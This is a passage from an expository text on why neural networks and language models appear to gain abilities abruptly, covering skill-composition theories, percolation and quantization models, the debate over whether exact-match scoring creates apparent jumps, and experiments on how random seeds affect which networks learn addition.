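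If gradient descent can repair a component that is nearly right, p in the pair model should instead be the probability that two components are close enough to a useful pair to be repaired. Suppose each component needs four particular signs, and training can fix one wrong sign in each. A random component has all four signs right with probability 1/16 and at most one wrong with probability 5/16. For a pair, that makes p 25 times as large, so a network needs only a fifth as many components to have the same chance of success. That chance still rises with network size in the same way and still depends on the random draw.

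The parity experiments also suggest that lucky initialization should matter most for skills that little of the training text exercises. Language models train on so much text that, for skills a large part of it exercises, they are probably like the networks with unlimited examples, where the gradient is clear and almost any initialization works. Rarely exercised skills are more like parity with scarce data, so whether a model acquires one could depend on whether some of its components happened to start with suitable weights.

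## How do models of combined skills explain abrupt gains?

Chance can also enter through the data, since different texts happen to require different combinations of skills. One may need irony and arithmetic, another wordplay and physics. Several theories of abrupt emergence place the randomness in these combinations and ignore the network's initial weights. They mostly take the individual skills for granted and ask how a system that learns them at an ordinary pace can suddenly show an ability that needs several of them.

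### Tasks that need every skill at once

Suppose a task needs ten skills and a model gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability s¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when s is 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9, and 90% at 0.99. If each skill improves steadily, success on the whole task still rises abruptly, with most of the gain coming after s passes 0.8. Exact-match scoring has the same effect on any answer with many parts, because every part must be right.

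Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, proposed that this explains part of the abrupt emergence in large networks. In their toy model, the network acquires each skill with a fixed probability p at every training step and never loses it. After t steps, the probability that it has all n skills is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With p = 0.01, the formula gives:

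| Training steps | One skill | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 65% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% | 83% |

Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for many skills as much sharper, which is true on a logarithmic axis. One skill takes 22 times as many steps to reach 90% as to reach 10%, while ten skills take only 2.9 times as many. The pair model behaves similarly when a capability needs more parts. On a linear axis, multiplication delays the climb without making it faster, since going from 10% to 90% takes about 220 steps for one skill and 300 for ten. The delay grows slowly as skills are added. Ten skills reach 50% after 269 steps and a hundred after 495, so once the single skills are in place, a great many combinations become available at nearly the same time.

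The team tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate pictures by turning random noise into an image step by step. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. Training covered four of these eight combinations. The hardest of the other four, a small blue triangle, differed in two features from the nearest training combinations. The model learned the training combinations first, then those that differed from them in one feature, at about the 20th pass through the data. It learned the small blue triangle abruptly at about the 40th pass.

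Separate tests of shape, size and colour showed that the model got shape and size roughly right early but kept drawing the triangle in red, the more common colour, until late in training. When two of three factors are already close to 1, the product of all three is close to the third. So the jump in this experiment came from one late skill and had little to do with the many random arrivals in the formula.

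The formula also needs the skills to be independent, and often they are not. When Okawa and colleagues chose training combinations that tied two properties together, the model drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested models with three skills. When the requested size lay outside the training range, they got the size right only about 37% of the time but got position and shape right 100% of the time, as independence would predict. When the requested position lay outside the range, the models also made more errors in size and shape. In one such model, 55% of these pictures contained an object with no recognisable shape, compared with 13% in a second run of the same design.

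*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that, besides having the skills, a model has to recognise that a task is a composition and match each skill to the right step. If a task needs three skills and a model performs each correctly 90% of the time, it would succeed about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. If it matched skills to steps correctly only half the time, its success rate would be about 36%. Learning to do the matching could therefore produce a jump in performance even if no individual skill improved.

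### What a falling loss implies about combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, try to derive competence at combinations of skills from the loss alone. They start from the fact that no model can predict text perfectly, because most sentences could continue in several ways. In the scaling law they use, which describes how the loss of the Chinchilla language models falls with scale, this unavoidable part is 1.61. Limited data adds 410.7/D^0.28 for D training tokens, which falls from 0.34 at 100 billion tokens to 0.18 at a trillion. The drop is small compared with 1.61, but it almost halves the avoidable loss from limited data.

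Avoidable loss is a sign of misunderstanding. Terry Winograd's classic example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on that question, all of it avoidable. Arora and Goyal imagine adding multiple-choice questions like this, called cloze questions, to every text in a test. They then assume that a model's average loss on the questions matches its avoidable loss on ordinary next-word prediction to within a factor of about 1.1. Their result depends on this assumption, which they call the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption, because the rest of the argument is counting. They prove only a weaker statement. For every word, there is some question that the model rarely gets wrong if its avoidable loss there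 is small, but the question is an artificial one about which of two lists the next word belongs to.

The randomness comes in through a graph with skills on one side and texts on the other. A link joins a text to each skill that a reader needs to understand it, and every text needs k skills drawn at random. The argument then runs as follows:

1. **From loss to failed texts.** A text counts as failed if the loss on its questions is at least 0.5. If the average loss is 0.05, at most 10% of texts can fail.
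2. **From failed texts to skills.** The failures might fall wherever they do most damage, so the proof allows any 10% of texts to be the failed ones. Random mixing limits the harm. Suppose that each text needs eight skills and that the model is hopeless at a fifth of all skills. Then 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of texts would need at least one hopeless skill, far more than the 10% that can fail. The theorem covers partial weakness too. By its formula, at least 80% of skills must succeed on at least 69% of the texts that need them. With 16 skills per text, the guarantee rises to 76%.
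3. **From skills to pairs.** Take a larger model with half the loss, so that at most 5% of texts fail, and join the texts at random two by two. A joined text fails if either half does, so at most 10% fail. It needs 16 skills, which we can treat as eight random pairs. This is the situation of step 2 with pairs in place of skills, so the same guarantee holds for pairs.
4. **From pairs to larger groups.** Cutting the original loss to a quarter gives the guarantee for groups of four, and cutting it to an eighth gives it for groups of eight.

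A tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the avoidable loss, which doubles the size of the skill groups that a model can handle. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After 10 trillion tokens, it should be good at most groups of eight. There are 10³² ways to choose eight skills in order, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

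The pairs in step 3 are a weak point because the two skills in a pair can come from separate texts that the proof joins end to end, without adding a question that needs both. A model can therefore pass by handling each half separately. The theory also takes the scaling law as given, so it does not explain why loss keeps falling on new text, where unseen combinations turn up. It does not predict a jump in any one ability either. Arora and Goyal prefer the phrase "slow emergence", since most tasks improve gradually with scale. The number of combinations within reach does rise abruptly, from 10,000 single skills to about 10⁸ pairs and then 10¹⁶ groups of four over two tenfold increases in scale.

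### The Skill-Mix test

A direct test must ask for several skills in one short text. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) drew k skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100. One request was for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and an inference of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q". GPT-4 graded the results, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

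GPT-4 was also the best writer among the 2023 models. It earned full marks on 94% of requests with two skills, 68% with three, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. These numbers fit the product rule fairly well. GPT-4 showed an average of 88% of the requested skills when asked for three, and only slightly less, 84%, when asked for six. Raising those shares to the third and sixth powers predicts that it would show every requested skill in 68% and 35% of cases. The actual rates were 70% and 29%.

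Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the combinations the training text could have contained. In a large public training corpus, an average skill on their list, leaving out the most common ones, appears in at most 1.44% of sentences, and an average topic in 0.22%. If skills occur independently, a corpus of 50 billion sentences contains at most 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion = 0.07 examples per combination of five skills and a topic, so at most 7% of the combinations can appear in it. In the strictest version of the test, GPT-4 still earned full marks on 12%, so more than a third of its successes were new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% of combinations can appear in the corpus, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8%. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills. Writers who use one rhetorical device may well use several, in which case the corpus would contain more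 combinations than estimated.

Skill-Mix shows that some models combine skills in ways they have not seen, as the theory predicts, but it is a poor test of the doubling rule. The rule requires the training data to grow with the model, and the three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, shared one training set. With ten times the weights, the number of skills at which performance collapsed rose from two to three. Nobody related the scores to the loss, either.

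Using more skills than before is also different from using familiar skills in a new arrangement. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) separates the two in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Reinforcement learning improved a language model's accuracy on puzzles with five numbers, though no training puzzle had that many. But the model first produced a given pattern of operations some time before it produced that pattern reliably. According to the paper, skills also should not all be treated as equally difficult, since division is harder than addition.

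### Random links and one large cluster

Arora and Goyal deliberately don't define what it means to combine two skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) does, treating skills as points with random links between some of them. It assumes that a model can combine two skills if a chain of links connects them. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) links two learned skills whenever they appear in the same text.

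Networks of random links have a true threshold. If points average fewer than one link each, they form many small clusters. Above that average, a single cluster suddenly contains a sizeable share of all points, which physicists call percolation. The share S satisfies $S = 1 - e^{-cS}$, where c is the average number of links per point. It is zero up to c = 1, then 18% at c = 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. The chance that five random skills all belong to the large cluster is S⁵, which is 0.02%, 7% and 32% at those last three values of c. The network itself changes abruptly, whereas the pair model has a smooth probability that only looks sudden. A task that draws on skills at several levels of difficulty averages several such curves, so its score rises more smoothly.

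*A Percolation Model of Emergence* tested the idea on transformers. It defines a capability as emergent if performance on a task that needs it improves nonlinearly with scale, several tasks improve together, and the model at that point learns some structure in the data that explains the improvement. This definition does not depend on whether anyone trained for the capability, so emergent capabilities in this sense are not the same group as unspecified ones.

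The team invented a formal language with a simple grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. About 80% of the training examples were ordinary sentences, 10% were scrambled sentences for the model to put in order, and 10% were sets of words for it to use in a sentence.

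Learning went through three phases:

- **Grammar.** After about 100 training steps, nearly all of the model's sentences were grammatical. It still did badly on the two special tasks.
- **Relations.** At about 1,000 steps, the model learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and accuracy went from almost zero to perfect. Shortly afterwards, both special tasks improved suddenly, mainly on sentences that need only grammar and relations.
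- **Descriptions.** After roughly 10,000 steps, the model began to learn which descriptions suit which entities. Accuracy climbed to 30–35%, while memory of the pairs it had seen could account for 20% at most.

The model had therefore inferred some pairs that were absent from its training data. Percolation offers an explanation. An entity and a property are linked if a sentence contains both. If "man" and "lawyer" both occur with "walk", and "man" also occurs with "tall", a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "tall". Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the theoretical threshold is the square root of 90 × 1,800, or about 402 links. At that threshold, an entity has 4.5 links on average and a property has 0.22. One entity's properties therefore link it to an average of 4.5 × 0.22 ≈ 1 further entity. Above the threshold, the chain keeps spreading until it covers much of the class.

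The theory predicts that the transition time grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the number of steps. The descriptive rules followed this law in experiments, but unscrambling did not. Its transition time grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, and nearly to the power 2 when the team doubled the number of entities. The researchers have no explanation for this.

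The law predicts how the transition point shifts, but not its location. In a class of this size, 402 links are only 0.25% of the possible pairs, and the first 10,000 training steps had probably included many times that share. One exposure to a link may not be enough for the model to learn it, or the network may need extra time to use the chains. Growth in the third phase was gradual, about proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. Percolation does not explain the most abrupt change in the experiment, the learning of relations, because its timing did not depend on the number of properties.

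### Many jumps under one smooth curve

If abilities appear abruptly, the loss of a language model might be expected to fall in steps as the model grows. In practice it follows a smooth power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reconcile the two with three hypotheses. What a model has to learn comes in discrete units, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some units reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. And the frequency with which predictions use the units follows a power law, so that the k-th most common unit has frequency

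$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

Suppose that α = 1 and that every prediction depends on exactly one unit, with a loss of 1 without that unit and 0 with it. The commonest unit then serves 61% of predictions, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%. The average loss is the total frequency of the units that the model still lacks:

| Units learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
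| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

When a model has learned n units, the sum of the frequencies of the units it hasn't learned shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$. With α = 1, each tenfold increase in units cuts the loss about tenfold. Learning the 101st unit then abruptly takes the loss from 1 to 0 on the predictions that need it, but lowers the remaining average loss by only 1%, so the average appears to fall smoothly.

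To derive a scaling law from this, Michaud and colleagues assume that every unit takes up the same number of weights, so a network with ten times the weights can hold ten times the units. The amount of data needed grows faster than the number of units. If a network needs 100 examples of a unit to learn it, it needs about 16,000 training examples to learn the tenth unit in the example and 1.6 million to learn the hundredth.

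The researchers tested the mechanism on 500 versions of the puzzle with hidden switches, each with 100 switches of which three matter. Extra inputs told the network which version it faced, and some versions were much more common than others. Small networks learned each version abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when the researchers varied the size of the network than when they varied the amount of data. They suspect that the random initial weights influence which versions a network learns. If so, luck would matter here as it did in the parity experiments, although the quantization model leaves it out.

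Real language models fit this account less well. Across the Pythia models, which are open models of different sizes trained on the same text, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens uses many units at once, but they admit that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

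They also looked for the units by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those for which training would change the weights in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Given how the loss falls with model size, the group sizes should follow a power law with a slope of −1.08. The team measured −1.24, which agrees with the prediction within the method's estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. But the test is loose, because a slope of −1.08 means that a tenfold larger model has a 17% lower loss, while −1.24 would mean a 42% lower loss.

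### Revisions since 2025

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) supports the idea that smooth loss curves hide sudden changes. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed only a simple skill, completing nouns that consist of several tokens. Splitting each token's loss into components revealed further breakthroughs at points where the token's own curve remained smooth. This is consistent with token predictions that depend on many units, though a sudden change in one component does not prove that the component is an indivisible skill.

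The assumption that units are independent has held up less well. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that it leaves out how skills depend on one another and combine. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports some evidence for such dependencies. In copies of language models saved during training, it finds that models learn component tasks before the composite tasks built from them. Multiplicative composition predicts that order, while a ranking by frequency alone does not require it.

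Another criticism is that the quantization model assumes sudden learning and does not derive it. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) contrasts it with a model in which each skill's strength is a product of weights in successive layers. When the product starts small, it grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, as in the network that chose between "mat" and "moon". Gradient descent therefore produces sudden gains during training in this model. Sudden gains from adding data or weights still depend on the assumption that a network learns a skill only if the data contain an example of it and the network has room for it.

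Two other studies extend the quantization model, in which Michaud and colleagues treat network size and data as separate limits on how many units a network can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits into one law for training that repeats a limited corpus. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when unique text is scarce. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the architecture's expressive power as a factor. An architecture that can represent a skill with fewer weights can fit more skills into the same number of weights, so the extended model predicts that the architecture's loss should improve faster with scale.

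### The adjacent possible

*Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) explains that, in Kauffman's "adjacent possible", each step changes which states a system can reach, so nobody can predict later states before the system gets there. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* compares this to choosing the next token, which fits poorly because a model chooses from the same fixed vocabulary at every step, whereas Kauffman's options expand. The model also chooses tokens after training, but the capabilities arise during it.

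The comparison works better for training, where learning one skill can put another within reach, as the order in which models learn composite tasks suggests. But the proposal gives no rate or threshold and no way to tell which capability is adjacent, so no observation could count against it. Kauffman's NK model, which the proposal leaves to future work, is more promising. In it, each of N components interacts with K others, and more interactions make the landscape that a search has to cross more rugged. The model would at least tie the difficulty of finding a capability to a number that researchers could vary.

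### Which ingredients of selection the theories use

Each theory uses different ones of the selection account's four ingredients:

| Theory | Random supply | Interactions | Selection criterion | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative composition (Okawa and colleagues) | Times at which skills arrive | The task needs all skills at once | None in the formula | Yes, the network never loses a skill |
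| Skill graph (Arora and Goyal) | Mixtures of skills in texts | Assumed but undefined | Next-token loss, through the scaling law | Not modelled |
| Percolation (*A Percolation Model of Emergence*) | Links between words in the data | Chains of links | None in the formula | Yes, links accumulate |
| Quantization (Michaud and colleagues) | None, the list of units is fixed | None, units simply add up | Next-token loss, most useful units first | Yes, learned units stay |
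| Adjacent possible | Not specified | Not specified | None | Only in that each state limits the next |

The quantization model comes closest to selection in the ordinary sense, but it has no random candidates to select from. The theories with random combinations have no step in which the loss rejects bad combinations. These theories are compatible with the selection account, which could explain where the single skills come from, but they would work equally well if gradient descent built every skill from scratch.

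## Are the jumps in language models real or made by the measurement?

Theories of combined skills try to explain abrupt gains, but some researchers doubt that most of these gains are abrupt. They think language models improve gradually and the usual ways of scoring them make this improvement look like a jump.

### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues collected published results from five families of language models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The models ranged from 2 million to 540 billion weights. For eight tasks, the team plotted the models' scores against the amount of computation that their training took. Scores stayed near chance, in some cases while the computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then rose well above it. Five of the examples, with model sizes in billions of weights, were:

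| Task | Family | First model above chance | Next smaller model | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Relating words such as "north" to positions in a grid made of text | GPT-3 | 175 | 13 | 13 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | Chinchilla | 70 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 | 7.1 | 39 |
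| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 | 62 | 9 |

In four of the five cases, the next smaller model in the family had about a tenth of the weights or fewer, so those curves can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved steadily between the two sizes.

Two members of the team also went through the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They judged that performance had jumped on 25 tasks with GPT-3 or LaMDA and on another 42 with PaLM, about a third of the total. Jumps were relatively rare on arithmetic and mathematics, and more common on analogies and emotional understanding.

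These results are from models built between 2020 and 2022. Many of the tasks are now easy for language models, including some that no model could do at the time, such as writing short programs. Even then, the thresholds did not depend on size alone. PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

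### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the observation that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on a token is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of $e^{-\ell}$, which therefore also rises smoothly. But many tests use exact-match scoring, which counts an answer only if every token is right. For an answer of L tokens with independent errors, the score is

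$$\left(e^{-\ell}\right)^L = e^{-L\ell}.$$

The accuracies of the tokens multiply just as the skills do in a task that needs ten skills at once, so with ten tokens, accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% per token again give scores of 11%, 35% and 90%. Going from 80% to 90% per token halves the average number of wrong tokens, from two to one, but about triples the exact-match score. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% accuracy per token would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it would usually score zero and appear to lack the ability entirely.

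GPT-3's most famous jump fits this account fairly well. Krakauer and colleagues give its accuracy on three-digit addition as 1%, 8% and 80% for models with about 6, 13 and 175 billion weights. If each model got the three digits right independently, its accuracy per digit would be 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit would then rise about 21 percentage points for the first doubling in size and an average of about 13 points per doubling after that, with no sudden acceleration. Real errors aren't independent, since a missed carry affects the next digit, so this is only a rough check.

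Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models that the public could query. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two worked examples in the prompt. By exact match, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smaller models scored above chance by exact match.

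Both scorings used the same answers, so the difference came entirely from the scoring method. But four models give little evidence about the shape of a curve. The largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest, so these results cannot rule out an abrupt change between those two sizes. Similarly, most of the 2022 curves cannot establish that a change was abrupt.

The team then examined the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them occurred under two of the collection's 39 scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The latter is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. How much the 92% means depends on how many tasks use those two scores, because most jumps would occur under widely used scores anyway. In a more direct test, the team replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the error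 in the probabilities themselves, on tasks where LaMDA had jumped. The jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Transformers that identified handwritten characters improved gradually at labelling single characters but abruptly at labelling several in a row correctly.

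These experiments prove that a score can create a jump, but not that scores created all the jumps in language models. The paper acknowledges that language models may still gain abilities abruptly. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Partial credit for what?

Wei and colleagues considered this objection in 2022. On three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, they tried every available score, including several that give credit for partly correct text, and performance jumped under all of them. They also measured the loss on six tasks. It improved even among small models that scored at chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues because the scores missed this improvement. On the three of these tasks that required written answers, however, the loss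 curve also bent at the model size where the score jumped.

A model's loss can improve without the model learning the task. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives each option a probability of 1% and spreads the rest over irrelevant words. If it learns that the answer should be one of the four letters, it might give each of them 20%. The loss on the right answer then falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but the model still can't tell which option is right. Wei and colleagues observed a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. The losses on right and wrong answers fell together up to a certain model size, but in larger models they diverged and accuracy rose.

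Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raised the same problem with the Brier score. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

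Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress on four-option questions. They suspect that Schaeffer's smooth LaMDA curves mostly show models improving while still doing worse than random guessing, and that only the largest model did better. This is plausible but not certain, because it depends on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options.

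Edit distance has a weakness too, because it ignores the size of an error. If the right answer is 578, then 579 and 978 score the same, though one is off by 1 and the other by 400. Both may be useless to someone who needs the sum. Exact match is often the score that matters in practice, because a payment with one wrong digit is the wrong amount and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. An ability can therefore become useful abruptly even if the model improved smoothly. Jumps can matter in practice for this reason, but it gives no evidence that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

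### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in a more controlled way. They trained 31 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the results against each model's training loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size and however much text they had seen.

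On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, performance improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, all models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved as it fell further. A model with a loss of 2.2 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. For the exam questions, the researchers repeated the test with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The threshold remained under both when they used 0.75 as the baseline for the Brier score.

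This is the best evidence that some thresholds do not come from scoring. But the curves bend at a loss of 2.2 and then climb gradually, so "threshold" describes them better than "jump". The value 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

Plotting against loss also helps to explain why jumps seem to occur at unpredictable sizes. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N weights follows roughly

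$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor that no model size can get below. An ability that needs a loss under η then appears at a size of

$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 2.0 and α is 0.3. An ability with a loss threshold of 2.1 then needs a model about ten times as large as an ability with a threshold of 2.2 does. Near the floor, a small difference in the required loss means a large difference in model size.

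### Continuous scores inside a training run

Much of the recent work follows single models through training, where saved copies are closer together than the sizes in a model family. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measures the margin between them, which is the log probability the model gives the grammatical sentence minus the log probability it gives the other. The margin avoids both of the earlier problems because it is continuous and compares a right answer with a wrong one. For most points of grammar, the margin rose during the same stretch of training as accuracy, while the overall loss fell smoothly, so the gains in accuracy did not come only from a pass-or-fail cut-off.

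*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of the right token can stay close to zero and then spike between two consecutive saved copies of a model. Although probability is continuous, it can also exaggerate how abrupt a change is. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 8 to 0, the probability is only 2% at the halfway point and then rises to 100%. A spike in probability is therefore weaker evidence of an abrupt change than a sudden fall in the loss on that token.

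Averages can also hide abrupt improvements, as the overall loss did in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. But an average over easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even if performance on each kind changes more smoothly, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. The book recommends checking a claimed jump with a continuous score, on questions of similar difficulty, with different prompts, and against measurements of the model's internal mechanism.

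The prompts matter because nearly all the 2022 cases included worked examples in them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, many separate jumps might reflect one general improvement in using examples. That cannot fully explain the threshold at 2.2, since one of the reading tests in Du's experiment had almost the same prompt format as the exam questions and improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the exams and word problems are harder.

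The most recent assessment is a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues. It concludes that the choice of score explains only some reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal activity. It is still an open question, they say, which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published a month earlier, still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The evidence favours the survey's middle position. The mirage argument is convincing for long answers scored by exact match, such as GPT-3's sums, but much less so for multiple-choice tests with a proper baseline.

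Barez and colleagues also warn that a sharp change in behaviour does not imply a sharp change in every part. In one controlled experiment they cite, a sudden improvement came from the combined contributions of many attention heads that gradually developed induction-like behaviour, not from a single head switching on.

### Jumps, chance and design

The dispute matters less to the selection account than one might expect. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that every part of GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually, addition would still be a capability that nobody specified in the training objective. Berti and colleagues likewise argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the physicist's sense.

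A smooth curve is not evidence against chance either. In the pair model, each network either has a useful pair or lacks one, but the share of networks that have one rises smoothly with size. The average score of a hundred networks at each size will therefore also rise smoothly and hide the all-or-nothing difference between individual networks, even if the score is continuous.

A jump isn't evidence of chance either, as the puzzle with hidden switches showed. The exam threshold could likewise come from a gradient that had been strengthening the right weights all along, or the four tests could depend on a shared component that training acquires at about that loss. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

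In that study, models that started from different random weights but had equal loss performed about equally well on MMLU. This does not rule out a large role for luck, because MMLU averages over 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, and luck on individual skills would largely cancel out even if the initial weights decided which capabilities a model acquired. A test of the selection account needs a narrow skill and many runs that differ only in their random seed. Most model families contain a single run of each size, and Zhao and colleagues found that such a series can look smooth or abrupt depending on the seed.

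## Does chance decide which language model acquires a capability?

Small networks take so little compute that researchers can train them hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. Zhao and colleagues did this with transformers that learned to add. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Each digit had a position marker, and the networks wrote their answers from the units upwards, so they could work out each carry before they needed it. In earlier research, transformers with these two aids had added numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any in their training data.

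All the networks converged on the training lengths. No 40-digit sum occurred in training, so the loss never rewarded one. Several methods of adding can fit the shorter sums, but only some of them work on longer ones, and the test shows which kind a network learned.

The team varied the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12 in six-layer networks, and the number of layers from 1 to 12 in networks with eight heads per layer. At each size, it trained 200 networks and tested each on 64,000 sums. At the smallest sizes, every network failed. At many larger sizes, the networks split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group.

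Successful networks appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two heads per layer, and Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Above it, the share of networks that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually with size, and so did those networks' average score. Networks had to be well above the minimum size before most of them succeeded.

### Why gradual odds look like a jump

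Suppose that the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a laboratory trains one network of each size. In 57% of cases, the results will show a single jump, with all the smaller networks failing and all the larger ones succeeding. In another 41%, at least one network will fail where a smaller one succeeded, and in the remaining 2% all five will fail or all five will succeed. A laboratory that saw the single jump could not tell from these results that the chance of success had risen by the same 20 points at every step.

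Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves among their own runs. On a second task, counting, they picked out the series of runs with the largest jump and the series closest to a straight line. The two series used the same data and training settings and differed only in their seeds. The same seed, such as seed 93, gives unrelated starting weights in a small network and a large one, so the points on one seed's curve are separate random draws.

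With many runs per size, the shape of the curve depends on how the scores are summarized. For addition, the mean score rose smoothly because it follows the probability of success, while the most common score jumped from failure to success when that probability passed one half. A curve with one run per size tends to show something close to the most common result.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that exact-match scoring can also produce a jump, so the team rescored the addition networks with a continuous measure. This was the highest loss on any single token of each answer, averaged over all sums. Averaging over all the tokens would have hidden the failures, since one wrong digit among 40 right ones barely changes the average. The networks still fell into separate groups, so the pass-or-fail cut-off had not created the groups.

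### When extra width lowers the odds

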